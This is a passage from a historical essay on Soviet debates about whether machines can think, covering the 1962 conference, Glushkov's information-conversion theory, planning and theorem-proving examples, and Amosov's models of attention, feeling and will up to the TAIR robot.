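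A simple scheme, which is not theirs, shows how this is possible. Suppose the fixed machine has 1,000 places, each of which can represent one element of the growing system. One binary digit records whether the element exists, and another records its state. If every element receives signals from two others, the place must also store their addresses. Ten digits are enough for an address, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so each place needs 22 digits and the machine needs 22,000 in all. The machine can then add an element by changing a digit from 0 to 1 and rewire the system by changing an address, without any change to its own wiring.

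If the growing system starts with 10 elements and doubles at every step, it has 640 after six steps, which the machine can still simulate. The simulation breaks down at the seventh step, which requires 1,280.

This work answers one objection to machine thought, that a brain grows and changes its connections while an engineer fixes a machine's wiring permanently, but it does not show that a machine can think. The limit on the number of elements matters less than it might seem, because a brain has a limit too.

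### Behaviour against labour

In the dispute over consciousness, one side used the black-box argument, which goes back to Turing, that machines should be judged by their behaviour, as other people are. The other side replied that consciousness necessarily includes a subjective element, whose specific character comes from labour and from the social relations people formed as society evolved.

The philosopher S. M. Shalyutin, one of the speakers on "the brain and the machine", defended this view in *Cybernetics, Thought, Life* (1964), the volume that grew out of the conference. He stressed that consciousness is social and that labour played the decisive part in forming it. The Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov made the point most forcefully, and directed it at Kolmogorov in particular. He wrote in 1962 that thinking belongs to a person with a brain, in unity with the outside world, and not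 to the brain itself. He saw intelligence as the work of generations of people, so he thought anyone comparing one brain with one machine was asking the wrong question.

The reply's claim that consciousness has a subjective side is hard to deny, and the black-box argument is consistent with it. The argument's supporters were asking how we can tell that anyone else has a subjective side. Opponents who also claimed that behaviour is not good enough evidence of this in a machine had to say what further evidence they had of it in other people.

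Labour and society were supposed to fill that gap. There is good reason to think that people need society to think as they do. Tondl mentions Helen Keller and the Soviet writer Olga Skorokhodova, who were both deaf and blind, as cases that cybernetics puts in a new light. Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and learned language only when a teacher began to spell words into her hand. Without the teacher she would hardly have become an author. But they communicated through a series of touches, and a supporter of the black box could ask why a machine should not learn from signals too. If thinking requires an upbringing among people, that does not rule out a thinking machine, but it does show how one would have to be educated.

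The social theory also explains too little about feeling. Most people believe that a dog feels pain when it yelps because someone has stepped on its paw, though it has never taken part in social labour. Labour may account for language, planning and awareness of oneself as a member of a group, but it is much less clear that it explains why there is any experience at all, the question the two sides were disputing.

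The conference did not settle the question. Semkov wrote that there was not yet a sufficient basis for a clear answer, and the participants adopted a plan for further research. The CIA was struck by how freely they had argued, and concluded two years later that Kolmogorov's school seemed to be winning the argument. Its evidence was fairly thin and came mainly from Kolmogorov himself, Glushkov and the three authors at the Kazan Aviation Institute. Kirtchik, who worked from the Academy's archives, finds that the view that eventually prevailed among Soviet specialists in artificial intelligence was much closer to Berg's, that a computer can assist human thinking but does not think.

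## Glushkov on machines that surpass their makers

Viktor Glushkov also spoke at the 1962 conference. In his report, "Thinking and Cybernetics", he asked whether a machine could be smarter than its creator. According to Semkov, he answered that it could in some kinds of mental work, and that in one of them, planning the national economy, this had already become a practical problem. An article with the same title appeared in *Voprosy filosofii* early in 1963, and another in the newspaper *Izvestia* that July.

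Glushkov took philosophy seriously. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi (2022), in *Еволюція філософських та соціально-економічних поглядів академіка В. М. Глушкова*, credit him with about twenty articles on philosophical questions. They also quote his recollection of reading Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* in the eighth grade and not resting until he understood every term. But he had trained as an algebraist, and his theory of thought does not depend on what a thinker is made of, much as algebra does not depend on what its letters stand for.

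### Thinking as the conversion of words

Glushkov began with a thinking system's inputs and outputs. As the CIA summarised his argument, one can code everything the system exchanges with the outside world as words in a fixed alphabet. *Introduction to Cybernetics* (Glushkov, 1964), a textbook that grew out of his Kyiv lectures, defines an alphabet as any finite set of objects and a word as any finite sequence of them. By this definition "dddd" is a word, and so is a whole book if the alphabet includes spaces and punctuation marks.

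In *Cybernetics, a Powerful Factor in Scientific Technical Progress* (1963), a translation of a 1962 article, Glushkov counts sunlight and the noise of a waterfall as information and holds that numbers can represent information of any kind. A digital camera, for example, divides a scene into small squares and records the brightness of each as a number.

Glushkov called a system whose input and output are both words an information converter. The simplest kind replaces one letter with another, as in a child's cipher. Answering a question is a far more complicated conversion, but studying it still means looking for the rules that turn one word into another. Some of these rules may involve chance, and some may change other rules over time in response to the surroundings.

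In the last step of his argument, Glushkov held that any rule for processing information, however complex, is a combination of a small number of elementary rules, and that a universal computer can carry out all of these in any order. People can therefore program any process whose rules they know, although this may take skilled staff a great deal of work. He concluded that such a machine can model any thought process "on the informational level".

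Machines can also follow rules that involve chance. The textbook suggests storing a table of random numbers, attaching a device that generates them, or calculating numbers that look random by squaring a number, keeping some of the middle digits, and squaring those. Glushkov warned that such a sequence eventually repeats. For example, 57 squared is 3249, whose middle digits are 24, and 24 squared is 0576, whose middle digits are 57 again.

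The first step, treating thinking as the conversion of words, matters most for the old dispute about whether a model of thinking thinks. If thinking is the conversion of words, then a machine that converts the same words by the same rules is thinking. Thinking would then be like addition, which a machine actually performs, and unlike the bouncing of a car's suspension, which a machine can only simulate. Someone who believes that thinking also involves feeling or wanting will object that Glushkov has left those out. He allows for this objection with the phrase "on the informational level" but doesn't answer it.

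Describing what the brain does as the conversion of words also does not show that a computer can do it. Glushkov's own textbook has a section on problems that no algorithm can solve, even though every question in them has a definite answer. His argument therefore also depends on the premise that the brain's conversions follow rules a machine can carry out.

A person answers only a finite number of questions in a lifetime, and a finite list of answers can always be programmed in principle. But a list covering every question someone might ask would have what Kolmogorov called a large number of entries, too many for anyone to compile. Glushkov's answer was more practical. He allowed that the brain's rules might be infinite in number, but thought that a model with enough of the essential ones would eventually behave as the brain does. His proposal has the same difficulty as Kolmogorov's "sufficiently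 complete" model, because somebody has to find out which rules are essential.

### A rule that changes itself

A machine that only follows rules can still change them, if one of them is a rule for changing the others. Here is a small example, which is not Glushkov's. A machine receives a series of letters, each either *a* or *b*, and after each one it predicts the next. It starts with two rules for predicting: after *a*, predict *a*, and after *b*, predict *b*. Under a third rule, whenever a prediction is wrong, the machine changes the predicting rule it has just used so that it gives the letter that actually came.

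Suppose the series is *a b a b a*.

| Letter received | What the machine had predicted | Prediction after *a* from now on | Prediction after *b* from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | nothing | a | b |
| b | a | b | b |
| a | b | b | a |
| b | b | b | a |
| a | a | b | a |

After two mistakes the machine predicts the alternating series correctly for as long as it continues. The programmer did not have to know the series in advance. If the series had consisted only of *a*'s, the same program would have kept its first rule.

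The machine can change the two changeable rules because they are stored in its memory as a two-letter word, which was *ab* at the start and *ba* at the end. The rule about rules is an ordinary rule that converts one such word into another. A programmer could let the machine change that rule too by adding a higher-level rule.

The example also shows what a programmer decides in advance. If the series is *a a b a a b*, the correct letter after *a* is sometimes *a* and sometimes *b*, so no choice of the two rules predicts every letter correctly. The machine keeps changing its rule for *a* and soon gets two of every three predictions wrong. It can learn any series in which each letter depends only on the one before, but to learn others it would need more memory and a different rule about rules. Glushkov's opponents could object that a person had set this limit, and he could reply that the limits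 of a child's learning also come from something the child did not choose.

### What the programmer does not know

Glushkov told the conference that even the simplest programs can establish facts independently of their authors, provided they use conditional jumps. A conditional jump is an instruction to continue from another place in the program if a condition holds. Suppose a program has to find the smallest number above 1 that divides 8,051 exactly. It divides 8,051 by 2 and checks the remainder. If the remainder is zero, it prints the divisor and stops. Otherwise it adds 1 to the divisor and jumps back to the division. After 82 divisions it prints 83, a number that appears nowhere in the program.

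This refutes the claim that a machine can give back only the facts people have put into it. But it is consistent with Lyapunov's 1954 position that the programmer has already solved the problem in principle, because the programmer here knew exactly how to look for the answer.

Glushkov had a reply to that as well, though the American translation garbles it. He seems to have meant that someone who can teach a machine to do something cannot necessarily do it himself. A running coach can be slower than the athletes he trains, and a programmer may likewise understand how a machine improves at a task without being able to match it, or even to follow how it reached a particular result. Wiener had cited the same fact as a warning in 1960, using the example of a checkers program that beat its programmer.

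### Evolution on a ring

In his boldest example, Glushkov said that a machine given the basic laws of heredity, mutation and natural selection could in theory go through every stage of evolution, up to as high a form of consciousness as one liked. He repeated that this would happen only on the informational level. The programmers would not need to include the physical history of the Earth. His Computer Centre in Kyiv had already run a limited experiment of this kind.

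The 1964 textbook contains a program for such a model and notes that Glushkov's colleague Aleksandr Letichevsky had run a somewhat different version on a computer. Letichevsky's run was probably the experiment Glushkov meant.

The model's world is a ring of points. Each point holds at most one automaton and may or may not have food. The food never runs out while an automaton is eating it, but its location changes according to a "law of nature" outside the program. At each step, an automaton uses its tables to determine its next state and whether to stay where it is or move one point left or right. Both depend on its current state, the states of its two neighbours, and whether there is food at its own point and the two points beside it. It can move only to an unoccupied point.

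Each automaton has two counters. One records its age, and the automaton dies when this passes a fixed limit. The other records hunger, which rises by one at each step without food and falls by one at each step with it. If hunger gets too high, the automaton starves.

An automaton that has just moved can reproduce if it is the right age and not too hungry. The parent keeps its tables and its age returns to zero, while a copy appears at the point it has left. The program replaces one entry in each of the copy's tables with a random value, so the offspring may behave slightly differently.

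Selection occurs without anyone scoring the automata. Suppose an automaton is at a point without food, there is food on the empty point to its right, and the entry in its table for this situation is "stay". It starves if the food doesn't move. If a random change in a copy has replaced "stay" with "move right", the copy reaches the food and may go on to reproduce. Even the simplest automata, with one living state, can meet 2⁵ = 32 situations. With three possible moves in each, they can behave in 3³², or nearly two quadrillion, ways. The programmer could not have examined them all and does not need to know which will do well.

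But he does influence what succeeds. In Glushkov's program an automaton must move to reproduce, so one that stays beside a permanent supply of food will die of old age without descendants. Anyone who saw the population become more mobile over time would have to remember that the rules had favoured movement from the start.

Semkov reports only that the Kyiv experiment gave "very interesting results". Later work supports Glushkov's general point better. In 1990 the American ecologist Thomas Ray filled a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Parasites, which Ray had not written, soon evolved and reproduced by using their neighbours' copying instructions.

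This is still very far from consciousness, and Glushkov claimed only that the rest was possible "in theory." Evolution on Earth took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and nobody knew how much of that a computer could leave out. A critic like Kol'man could also accept the whole experiment and still say that it had produced only a model of a conscious being. Glushkov's qualification about the informational level suggests that he did not want to argue over this.

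### Anokhin's objection

The physiologist Petr Anokhin thought machines could solve only problems that people had set them, using methods that people had put into them. He did not oppose cybernetics. He had studied feedback in the nervous system since the 1930s, and at the conference he asked philosophers to explain why things as different as organisms and machines had a common architecture.

According to the CIA, Glushkov and the control engineer A. A. Feldbaum answered that some machines already set themselves a series of separate, smaller problems and solved them in the course of solving a complicated one. Feldbaum had good reason to think of such machines, because he worked on controllers that have to experiment on what they control to find out how it behaves.

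Glushkov's textbook has a program that works in this way. Suppose a furnace has two controls and uses 10 units of fuel an hour, and the machine has to reduce this figure. It turns the first control up by one notch, and consumption falls to 9.2. It puts the first control back and turns up the second, and consumption rises to 10.6. The first change helped by 0.8 and the second did harm of 0.6, so the machine turns the first control up by 0.8 of a notch and the second down by 0.6. Then it starts again, because conditions in the furnace may have changed in a way that nobody foresaw. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

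People told this machine to save fuel, but they did not ask it what the second control would do at a particular moment. The machine had to pose that question itself and answer it by experiment. The example refutes Anokhin if he meant that people set every problem a machine solves, but not if he meant that they set the main problem, which the machine solves the others to address. In that case, he could add that the programmer had also decided what kind of question the machine would pose.

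Glushkov largely agreed with this second claim. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi quote a short text of his, also called "Thinking and Cybernetics", in which he finds it quite conceivable that people will build machines and programs that set tasks for themselves and for one another. He adds that the most important part of understanding the world will always be reserved for humans, including choosing the most general tasks in transforming nature and developing society.

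Anokhin and Glushkov drew the line between machines and people in almost the same place, but for different reasons. Anokhin based it on what machines were able to do. Glushkov expected their abilities to keep growing, and relied on machines' place in society to keep the most general goals under human control. If he was right about their abilities, those goals stay with people only because people decide that they should.

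Berg and colleagues held that a machine that writes its own program is still carrying out a human design. Glushkov could also accept this view, since a human design can produce something that no human could have worked out.

### Smarter than a person but not than society

According to the CIA's summary, Glushkov told the conference that a machine can be smarter than one person or even a group of people, but never smarter than human society as a whole. He attributed this to historical necessity, since people had created machines for their own use and not the other way around.

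Taken alone, this is a weak reason, because making something does not guarantee being more capable than it. Glushkov gives a better reason in the text that Pikhorovych and Samarskyi quote. He writes that the idea of collective human reason must always include whatever people have created to strengthen it. By this definition, the best machine in the world is part of humanity's intelligence and so cannot exceed it.

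This makes the limit certain, but only because Glushkov counts what machines can do as part of what people can do. By the same reasoning, a company is at least as good at arithmetic as the computer it owns, even if nobody on the staff can add. His limit would hold even if machines made every discovery. Most people would want to know whether machines could become far smarter than all living people combined, and the limit does not rule that out.

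At the end of his conference report, Glushkov predicted that "man's automatic helpers" would discover and use more and more of the laws of nature, "surpassing human consciousness". "Surpassing" is the word in the American translation, but "bypassing" would fit the sentence better. If he meant "bypassing", he expected society to depend on knowledge that no person had, but still thought that the human role in thinking would become more important. People would still have to decide what the knowledge was for, which would require some way of understanding it.

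### The whole adult population in offices by 1980

In the 1962 article, Glushkov put the theory to practical use. He wrote that new equipment had raised productivity in some branches of industry and agriculture tens or even hundreds of times over the previous 25 to 30 years, while people in accounting and planning still relied on the abacus. Desk calculators would make them only somewhat faster.

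The planners' work kept growing along with the economy. One person can absorb and remember only so much in a working day, and Glushkov argued that adding staff helps less and less, because an office's capacity to process information grows more slowly than its staff. According to what he called preliminary figures, if the country tried to solve all its new economic problems only by hiring more administrators, its entire adult population would have to work in administration, planning and accounting by 1980.

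The article does not include the calculation. As an illustration, if one adult in ten did such work in 1962 and the population stayed constant, the number would have to grow by nearly 14 per cent a year to include every adult by 1980. Glushkov did not expect this to happen, and it did not. He used the forecast to show that hiring could not be the answer. But it leaves out the possibility that planners would leave many of the new problems unsolved and make do with rough plans. Glushkov himself complained that most plans in use were far from the best possible.

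He used two results from Kyiv to show what a computer could do instead, the first of them in railway planning. A line with gentle slopes is cheap to run but needs a lot of digging, while a line that follows the ground is cheap to build but expensive to run. Experienced engineers took many months to plan a thousand kilometres, and they could compare only a few of the possible profiles. In 1961 the Computer Centre and a Moscow research institute for transport construction wrote a program that found the best profile in two hours on the "Kiev", the Centre's own computer. Its profiles were on average 10 per cent cheaper than the institute's earlier choices. This saved ten million roubles on a thousand kilometres of line, more than the state had spent on the Computer Centre since it opened.

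Engineers could not do this by hand because there are too many possible profiles. With 20 points along a line and 10 possible heights at each, there are 10²⁰ profiles, and checking them all at a million a second would take about three million years. But if the cost of each stretch depends only on the heights at its two ends, a machine can work along the line and keep only the cheapest way of reaching each height at each point. That takes 100 sums for each of the 19 stretches, or 1,900 in all. The textbook discusses a method of this sort under the name "sequential analysis of variants", and the railway program probably used something similar.

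The second result was a plan for transporting the 1961 sugar-beet harvest in south-western Ukraine. The computer's plan was 8 per cent more economical than the one from the republic's planning bodies. Glushkov credited it with saving 120,000 roubles and 12,000 goods wagons.

| | Railway profile | Sugar-beet transport |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Choice of the transport research institute | Plan of the Ukrainian planning bodies |
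| Improvement | 10 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Saving | 10 million roubles per 1,000 km | 120,000 roubles and 12,000 goods wagons |

These were his own institution's results, and the railway saving was a calculation about construction projects. They are still good evidence that a machine can beat its makers at a task they understand. The programmers knew what they wanted and how to compare two plans, but none of them could have found the best plan unaided. By Glushkov's estimate, the "Kiev" did arithmetic about 200,000 times as fast as a person with a desk calculator, so it did not have to be clever in any wider sense.

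Planning a whole economy was much harder. In both earlier cases, everybody agreed that a cheaper plan was better. A country that wants housing, steel and hospitals has no single measure like cost for comparing plans, and must decide how much of one to give up for another. Glushkov wrote that capitalism distorts the idea of an optimal plan by identifying it with the highest profit, but he did not say in the article what a socialist computer should maximise instead.

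Glushkov said he wanted to build a single automated system to collect and process information for the entire country. Kitov (2023) writes in *Пионер информатики и кибернетики* that Keldysh introduced Glushkov to Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy head of the government, in 1962, and that Kosygin liked the idea. Kitov's father, Anatoly, had proposed a national network three years earlier and lost his post. By 1964 a commission under Glushkov had drafted a plan to link more than a hundred large computing centres with about 20,000 smaller ones at factories and other organisations. The leaders of the Central Statistical Administration opposed the plan, and years of redrafting followed.

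The American military's computer network, ARPANET, revived official interest in the plan after 1969. Now called OGAS (the Russian initials for a nationwide automated system), it was included in the directives of the 1971 Party congress, but the government never built the whole system. Kitov blames managers who did not want a computer reporting on them and the leaders' ignorance of technology. He also suggests that American intelligence may have interfered, but gives no evidence. Parts of the plan did come into use. Kitova and Kitov (2023), in *Идеолог цифрового государства В. М. Глушков*, describe a system in Ukraine that let planners quickly correct imbalances between what some industries produced and what others needed.

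### Theorems

Glushkov expected machines to help run science as well as the economy, and he made the same kind of argument for both. He wrote in 1962 that if the number of scientists kept growing at its current rate, the whole population of the world would be doing science in 100 to 150 years. His remedy was to automate research, beginning with proving new mathematical theorems and constructing new physical theories. He hoped the time was "not too distant" when machines would help on a large scale to develop the foundations of mathematics and natural science, as well as doing the calculations.

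The textbook explains how a machine might prove a theorem. It uses a notation from the German logician Gerhard Gentzen, in which an arrow means that if everything on its left is true, then at least one thing on its right is true. Let A stand for "it is raining" and B for "it is snowing". The machine has to prove that if it is not either raining or snowing, then it is not raining:

¬(A ∨ B) → ¬A

The machine works backwards and removes one logical sign at a time. A statement that begins with "not" can lose the "not" if it moves to the other side of the arrow. Moving the left-hand statement gives

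→ ¬A, A ∨ B

and moving ¬A gives

A → A ∨ B.

An "or" on the right can become a comma, which leaves

A → A, B.

No signs are left to remove, and A appears on both sides, so the line must be true. Writing the lines in reverse order gives the proof.

The logician Hao Wang had programmed a computer with rules like these. His procedure could prove almost all the theorems in one large part of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Glushkov knew that this would not carry over directly to hard problems. No procedure can decide every statement even in that part of logic, and the number of possible proofs to search quickly becomes enormous. He recommended larger steps and intermediate goals close enough together for a machine to search everything between them.

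Machines now do what Glushkov hoped they would. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

Glushkov gave no date, so it is unclear whether he expected this to take less than 64 years. He was less accurate about the method, since today's models learned their mathematics largely from what people had written and do not search through Gentzen's rules one by one. Computer proof checkers are much closer to what his textbook describes, because they accept a formal proof only when every small step follows from a fixed rule. The Erdős result also fits the distinction he made in 1962, because the model found what mathematicians had missed for 80 years, but a person had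 asked the question.

### Dates and immortality

Glushkov later claimed that he had always avoided rash predictions. After Glushkov's death, his colleague Boris Malinovsky published recollections in which Glushkov described how the first successes in machine translation led many scientists to announce that computers would translate better than professionals within five years. Glushkov said he had soon seen the mistake, perhaps because he had studied philosophy.

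The 1962 article mostly supports him. It gives no year by which machines will be more intelligent than people. Its two dated forecasts, that everyone would work in an office by 1980 and that everyone would be a scientist within 150 years, describe what would happen if people did *not* automate. But Glushkov also wrote that the basic principles that would bring machine translation into wide use were already clear. This undated forecast was too optimistic. Translation programs came into wide use only decades later, and the best of them learn from examples instead of following a grammar written by people.

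This report knows Glushkov's most startling forecast only from a retelling by Pikhorovych and Samarskyi. They credit him with the idea of "informational immortality", that one could record anybody's consciousness on a computer and it would go on working after the person's death, but they give no quotation or date. They consider the idea very naive. In their view, consciousness belongs to people's activity together, and Glushkov shared a common mistake of his time in treating it as a function of a single brain.

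The idea follows naturally from his theory of thought. If a person's thinking consists of converting words by rules, a computer given all those rules would respond as that person would have. Glushkov's 1962 argument supports only this conclusion about the computer's responses, and leaves open whether the dead person would be there to experience anything.

Finding the rules would also be harder than the word "record" suggests. Suppose an observer watches the letter-guessing machine after it has learned the series *a b a b*. He notes that it always predicts *b* after *a* and *a* after *b*, and builds a copy with those two rules. While the series alternates, both machines make the same predictions. When the series changes to a run of *a*'s, the original makes one mistake and adjusts, but the copy keeps predicting *b*.

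## Amosov's models of the mind

Glushkov described thinking by the words that go into a system and the words that come out. Nikolai Amosov, the heart surgeon at the same institute, came to the subject through his patients. He wanted to model what happens between the input and the output, using parts that stood for ideas, feelings and intentions.

### A surgeon among cyberneticists

Amosov qualified as a doctor in 1939 and as an engineer a year later, then served as a field surgeon during the war. When he took up heart surgery in Kyiv, he designed his own heart-lung machine, which did the work of the heart and lungs during operations. Around 1960 Glushkov gave him a department of biological cybernetics.

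Amosov explained what surgery had to do with cybernetics in *Моделирование сложных систем* (Amosov, 1968), a popular booklet on modelling complex systems. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient's body before a difficult heart operation. Someone then has to adjust the flow and temperature of the blood, the mixture of gases and the doses of drugs, though nobody can fully predict how the body will react. Amosov suggested testing each step on a computer model before carrying it out on the patient, then using the patient's response to correct the model before the next step.

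Amosov had noticed that doctors can rely on imprecise treatment as long as the body corrects their errors. A critically ill patient's body can no longer do this, so medicine fails when the patient most needs it. He thought that teachers and governments were in a similar position. He opened the booklet by blaming illness, the difficulties of raising children and bad social relations all on people not knowing how to control complex systems.

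### Guessing before measuring

An exact model of an organism needs, for each part, a formula that gives the part's output for any input. Amosov thought that physiologists and psychologists had collected many facts but hardly any such formulas, and that biologists ran their experiments too loosely to obtain them. He estimated that redoing the experiments properly would take decades.

Amosov used heuristic modelling to start without the formulas. A specialist already has some idea of how the system works, for example that fear makes an animal more alert. He draws the parts and the links between them, guesses the missing quantities and runs the model on a computer. Where the model behaves differently from the real system, he changes his guesses. Amosov called such a model a modern kind of hypothesis, and expected it to help experimenters decide what to measure and so avoid unnecessary work.

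The modeller also has to choose a level of detail. Amosov wrote that someone studying how a faulty heart valve affects the circulation can start with whole organs and ignore their molecules. This would be pointless for cancer, because the disease begins in the molecular mechanism that controls cell division. His models of the mind start well above the single nerve cell, so they can succeed only if thinking, like circulation, can be modelled without the lower levels, and nobody knew whether it could.

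Another risk is that a modeller who can change his guesses freely can make a bad model fit. Suppose an animal pulls towards food with a force of 12 units. One modeller puts its hunger at 3 and multiplies by 4, while another puts it at 6 and multiplies by 2. Both models give the right answer. If a day without food adds 2 to the animal's hunger, the first model predicts a pull of 20 and the second a pull of 16, so an experiment can show that at least one is wrong. (The example is not Amosov's.) Amosov's method needs testing on new cases like this, because agreement with behaviour the modeller has already seen proves little.

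### Models on several floors

Amosov formulated his hypothesis about the brain in 1964 and published it the next year in *Modelling of Thinking and the Mind*, which came out in English in 1967. He developed it in the booklet and in *Artificial Reason* (1969). According to a history of his department, reproduced on a website about old robots as *1972-5 – TAIR Autonomous Robot*, the 1965 book was the staff's "bible" for a couple of decades. Amosov set out to model the whole mind of a person living in society, whereas other researchers modelled memory, perception or learning separately.

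According to the department's history, Soviet scientists received the book with mild hostility, but nobody in authority rejected it, as they certainly would have five or ten years earlier. By then, Nikolai Bernstein and others had weakened the hold of Pavlov's followers on physiology. Amosov's position as a deputy of the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, also helped, because it made his theories look ideologically acceptable at a time when bookshops still shelved psychology under "The Theory of Marxism-Leninism".

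In Amosov's theory, knowing something means having a model of it in the brain, made of nerve cells whose links have grown stronger with use. The models form layers, which he called floors. The receptors of the eye, ear and skin are on the lowest floor. In one of his examples, receptors *a* and *b* together excite a model A on the second floor, and *d* and *f* excite a model B. A and B together excite a third-floor model that stands for the whole picture.

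Other models respond to a sequence of events, and Amosov used them to explain foresight. If an animal has met the same sequence many times, the beginning is enough to excite the model of the whole sequence, and the animal can act before the rest happens.

A model on a higher floor covers more of the world but preserves fewer details. The match between floors is only approximate, so several slightly different pictures can excite the same model, and nobody could reconstruct the original picture from it. Amosov believed this was the only way to know anything complex, because a memory that kept every detail would have to be unimaginably large. Separate models record qualities such as loudness and speed, which is why people can understand the same sentence differently when the tone of voice changes.

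### Attention in a network of four nodes

In Amosov's account, a single glance can excite models of a thing, its parts and its qualities at once. He supposed that the brain prevents chaos with what he called a system of amplification and inhibition, which at each moment strengthens the most active model and holds back the others. He called the result attention and considered it the first stage of consciousness. He explained the subconscious as the weak continuing activity of the models held back, not as a separate region of the brain.

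To calculate how such a network behaves, Amosov recommended dividing time into short steps and treating all the inputs as constant within each step. He described the process in words and left the modeller to choose the formulas. One simple choice, which is not his, is

new activity = ½ × old activity + sum of (weight × activity of each linked node) + outside input.

The ½ makes activity fade unless something renews it. A weight measures how strongly one node excites another.

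Suppose a deer has seen some berries and glimpsed what may be a wolf. It has one node each for "berries", "wolf", hunger and fear. Hunger excites "berries" with a weight of ½. "Wolf" excites fear with a weight of 2, and fear excites "wolf" with a weight of 1. The deer's empty stomach adds 3 to hunger at every step. After each step, the attention system adds 1 to the more active of "berries" and "wolf" and subtracts 1 from the other.

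| | Berries | Wolf | Hunger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Step 1, before attention acts | 7 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Step 1, after attention acts | 8 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Step 2, before attention acts | 7 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Step 2, after attention acts | 6 | 9.5 | 6 | 6 |

In the first step, "berries" keeps half of its 8 and receives half of hunger's 6, which makes 7. "Wolf" keeps 2 and receives nothing, because there is no fear yet, but the glimpse raises fear to 2 × 4 = 8. In the second step, fear adds 8 to "wolf", which overtakes "berries", and the deer's attention moves to the wolf. Without the fear node, "wolf" would have fallen to 0.5 and the deer would have kept looking at the berries.

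The example also shows how sensitive such models are to guesses. In a third step, fear would jump to 22, since it and "wolf" excite each other faster than they fade. A modeller would have to add a ceiling or choose smaller weights. Amosov described a similar danger in the brain, writing that the unchecked strengthening of certain models can distort everything a person believes about the present and the future, and end in mental illness.

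### Feelings and will

In Amosov's theory, feelings such as hunger are models of the state of the body and its needs. Events outside the body can set off other feelings, such as fear and anger. Feelings supply the attention system with its energy. He wrote that an animal sees everything but mostly recognises what worries or interests it. Curiosity, also a feeling, makes an animal or a person investigate something that matches no model in memory. A machine without feelings would therefore need people to tell it what to attend to.

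Amosov also used feelings to explain how people make decisions. A person imagines several actions, notes how pleasant or unpleasant each would be, and carries out the best. He also has models of other people, which Amosov labelled "not-I", and their imagined feelings affect his own. Suppose a hungry father has one loaf. If he imagines eating all of it, he expects 6 units of pleasure for himself, but picturing his hungry child costs him 9, so the total is −3. If he imagines sharing it, he expects 3 units from the bread and 4 from the child's relief, which makes 7, and he shares it. (The loaf and the numbers are only an illustration.)

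These models of other people partly answer Ilyenkov's objection to treating thought as the work of a single brain. Amosov agreed that society forms the mind, and tried to show how. As he described it, upbringing strengthens the links between a situation and the action society requires, until they outweigh the links from bodily needs. It can even create new feelings, such as a sense of duty. Ilyenkov could still have objected that society appears in this account only as traces in one person's head.

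Amosov thought that training the will meant strengthening a person's models of his ideals and of self-control. This explains why self-control takes practice and why it can fail when someone is very hungry or frightened. Some readers will feel that the account leaves out the person who decides, because the strongest model determines the decision. One could reply that the person consists of these models, and that a decision is his own when the models of his ideals are the strongest.

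Amosov thought that a machine could have feelings and a will. He held that a complex system's behavior depends more on how it processes information than on its matter and energy, so the same program could run on different physical processes. Although living things consist mainly of proteins, he found it quite conceivable that people would build artificial systems that move, grow, respond and adapt as living things do. He described feeling and willing as programs too, so the same reasoning applies to them. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that a feeling is more than its effect on attention and choice.

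In 1968 Amosov proposed to begin with an "artificial intellect" that would reproduce only the way the brain handles meaning, without the emotions. It would do much of the work of processing the rapidly growing scientific literature, but it would not yet model a personality, with creativity and a will. He therefore thought that a complete mind needed feelings and a will, but that some useful intelligent machines did not. Today's language models partly support this distinction, because they can summarise scientific papers although nobody built hunger or fear into them.

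### The names on the nodes

The deer's network contains only numbers, and the words "wolf" and "fear" are labels for the reader. If someone renamed the four nodes "invoice", "telephone", "deadline" and "curiosity", the same numbers would describe an office worker who looks up from an invoice to answer the telephone. So it is hard to see why the original network should count as a model of fear. In 1976 the American researcher Drew McDermott made this complaint about artificial intelligence in general. He advised programmers who had called part of a program "understand" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

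Amosov did not discuss this objection in the 1968 booklet, but he discussed how symbols get their meaning. A written description "comes alive", he wrote, only when somebody reads it and forms a model in his own brain, and each reader's model is slightly different. He thought a working computer model was a new kind of description because it could act without passing through anyone's brain. He also thought that a model on a higher floor gets its content from the models below it and, through them, from the receptors.

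If the "wolf" node responds when wolves are in front of the deer, and its activity makes the deer run, then it is connected to wolves whatever anybody calls it. Renaming it "telephone" would be a mistake, because it would still respond to wolves. The same is true of the "hunger" node if it responds to an empty stomach or, in a robot, to a battery running down.

The answer works only for a network with real receptors and something real to control. It does not apply to a program in which a person types in the words and reads the result, and much of what Amosov wanted to model was of that kind. Abstract ideas are also difficult, because no receptor responds to a concept such as justice. Amosov listed converting verbal descriptions into working models as an unsolved problem, and thought abstract concepts would be the hardest part.

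### From simulated agents to TAIR

The department first tested its networks in computer programs. *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks* (Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues, 1973) proposed using semantic networks, whose nodes stand for concepts, to plan, make decisions, form complex concepts and evaluate situations, and described some experiments. The group also simulated agents that moved about in an environment. Such experiments are cheap and easy to repeat, but the programmer creates the agent's whole world and can supply the locations of obstacles, which a machine outdoors has to find for itself.

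Ernst Kussul, one of Amosov's researchers, wanted to build a machine that could do this. According to the department's history, Amosov at first strongly objected to the digression into hardware, but his staff persuaded him. Between 1972 and 1975 they built TAIR, which the history calls the first autonomous transport robot in the Soviet Union. *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko, 1975) describes the network that controlled it.

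TAIR was a three-wheeled motorised barrow with a rangefinder and touch sensors. Its network was built in hardware, with a transistor circuit for each node and a resistor for each link. A smaller resistor made a stronger link because, by Ohm's law, it let more current through. As an illustration, a node at 6 volts would send 3 milliamperes through a 2,000-ohm resistor but only 1 milliampere through a 6,000-ohm one. Where several links met, their currents added up, so the circuit produced the weighted sum from the deer example without any calculation.

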